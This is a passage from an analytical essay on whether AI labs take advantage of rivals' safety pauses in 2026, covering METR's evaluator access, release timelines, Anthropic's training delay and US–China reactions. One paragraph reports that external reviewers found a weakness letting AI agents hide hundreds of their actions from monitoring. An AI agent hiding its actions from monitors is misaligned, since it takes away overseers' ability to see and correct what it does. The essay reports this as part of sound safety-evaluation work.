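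On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

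UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thought the removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

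Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Giving a few outsiders deep access is a compromise. In Gan's terms, they can report how much care a lab takes without revealing its capability research to competitors.

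METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, ran a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. A rival reading this would learn that OpenAI had allowed an outside review, but couldn't be sure the weaknesses were fixed.

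METR also studied how fast Anthropic was developing AI, analysing internal data and interviewing staff from mid-August to late October. The project began before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

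METR's findings complicate the idea that rivals could easily pass a careful leader. Anthropic was calling for slower development, but anyone who read the findings would have concluded that the company itself was getting faster. The comparison covers a whole year, so it can't show how much a pause of a few weeks slowed Anthropic down. But it gave rivals little reason to think they could take their time, or that a small cut in safety would put them ahead.

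Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Rivals could see roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not its methods.

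Amodei believes that companies copy one another's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and he names no company or practice. Still, his explanation is plausible, because a firm can match a popular safety practice to attract staff without caring whether its rival has slowed down.

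Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If so, rivals would speed up because Anthropic is fast, rather than to exploit its caution.

### Who kept releasing models?

Releases continued throughout the pauses. The table compares them with the dates on which signs of caution became public. Its sources are Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* for Anthropic's releases from late September and its share prospectus, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) for Google's November release, and press reports from the time for the rest.

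| Date in 2026 | Caution that rivals could see | Release or launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 August | | Meta's Muse Glimmer and xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a partial pause | |
| About 1 September | Anthropic reveals a partial pause | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
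| 25 September | OpenAI's second pause is public by now | |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a training delay | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic gives details of the delay | |

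Meta and xAI released their August models before OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, but probably before it knew about the pause. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, far too soon to have built the model in response.

Google is the strongest candidate for a developer that took advantage of its rivals' restraint. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run and OpenAI had just called off a release. Google surely knew much of this, and the site relayed one reaction that Google wasn't slowing down at all. But all four models belong to the same family, so Google may have finished them at around the same time. A lab can also release models often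 and still test each one properly. The releases would count as overtaking only if Google cut its tests or brought dates forward because its rivals were holding back, and no public evidence shows that it did.

Meta is an even weaker case. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but ETV Bharat reported that he also pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. We would need to know what Meta did with the extra time to judge whether it had become more or less careful.

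### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. He wasn't responding to restraint by China, which hadn't announced any. He refused to let American companies slow down because he feared a rival that he expected to keep going. His remark sounds like a description of a race for a final prize, in which Fudenberg and Koh's threat to start racing again no longer deters a rival.

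The Chinese reaction was hostile too. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep American dominance. A Chinese reader had some reason to see it that way, since the Indian Express reported that Amodei wanted any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and that he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. A rival may not regard a promise of caution as restraint when it comes with restrictions meant to slow that rival down.

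Neither government's statements show that it sped up because the other side's companies were being careful. There was also some cooperation. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on independent evaluation. The accord asks companies to be more open but does not set a common pace for AI development.

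Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would go much further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

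His proposal resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a pause that depends on how the rival responds. It would be the most direct test yet of whether rivals respond to visible caution by holding back or by trying to overtake. The companies' pauses so far have been too small to test this.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining its next model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) On 30 November, Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if the work on security and alignment wasn't going well enough.

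The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would offset part of the delay.

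Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But under Gan's assumptions, a lab that stopped all capability research for six weeks but kept adding chips would finish the 18-month development described earlier only about two weeks late. Its chance of winning against two similar rivals would fall by less than one percentage point. A rival that made the same calculation would see little reason to cut corners.

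Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought even this short wait would help prevent a runaway loop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the rule would add 84 days in total.

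Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The delay is more believable because it appears in a prospectus, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Even so, rivals can't check how much capability research continued during the delay.

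OpenAI replied within hours but did not announce that it would go faster. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, which would loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI also promised to publish its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text, which it considers its best approximation of a model's IQ. If other labs did the same, each could more easily tell how far ahead its rivals were.

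OpenAI said in a statement that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI didn't say that a rival had sped up to exploit the pause. It would have lost some ground even if other labs had kept working at the same pace.

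An earlier delay by Anthropic also doesn't show that a rival sped up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, this is the largest sacrifice in the record. But a rival could have closed the gap without speeding up, so we would need evidence that it took more risk because Anthropic waited.

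### Why the record is hard to read

The pauses were short, and rivals often learned about them late. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had made the pause public by 25 September, about six days before training resumed, so a competitor that wanted to exploit it would have had less than a week to change its plans.

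OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause, rivals had no public announcement that it was over. A detection lag like this one can let a developer build a lead before its rivals react. A rival might have raced against a company that it wrongly believed had stopped, or relaxed because it no longer saw the company as a threat. There is no evidence that either happened.

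Developers also kept selling and improving their products while they paused parts of their research. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra for release during its August pause. Anthropic released two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The listing could explain that timing by itself, without Anthropic exploiting OpenAI's caution, because investors about to buy shares had an interest in a strong product line.

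Investors may also reward caution, or at least not punish it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines. As Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. If investors value a reputation for safety, a company might announce a pause mainly to impress them, and its rivals might copy the announcement for the same reason.

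A company that exploited a careful rival would be unlikely to admit it, so the lack of a confirmed case isn't strong evidence that it never happens. The most useful evidence would be internal records showing that a lab shortened its tests or released a model earlier than planned after learning that a rival had paused. Embedded evaluators might see such records if the company lets them examine how it sets release dates as well as its safety work.
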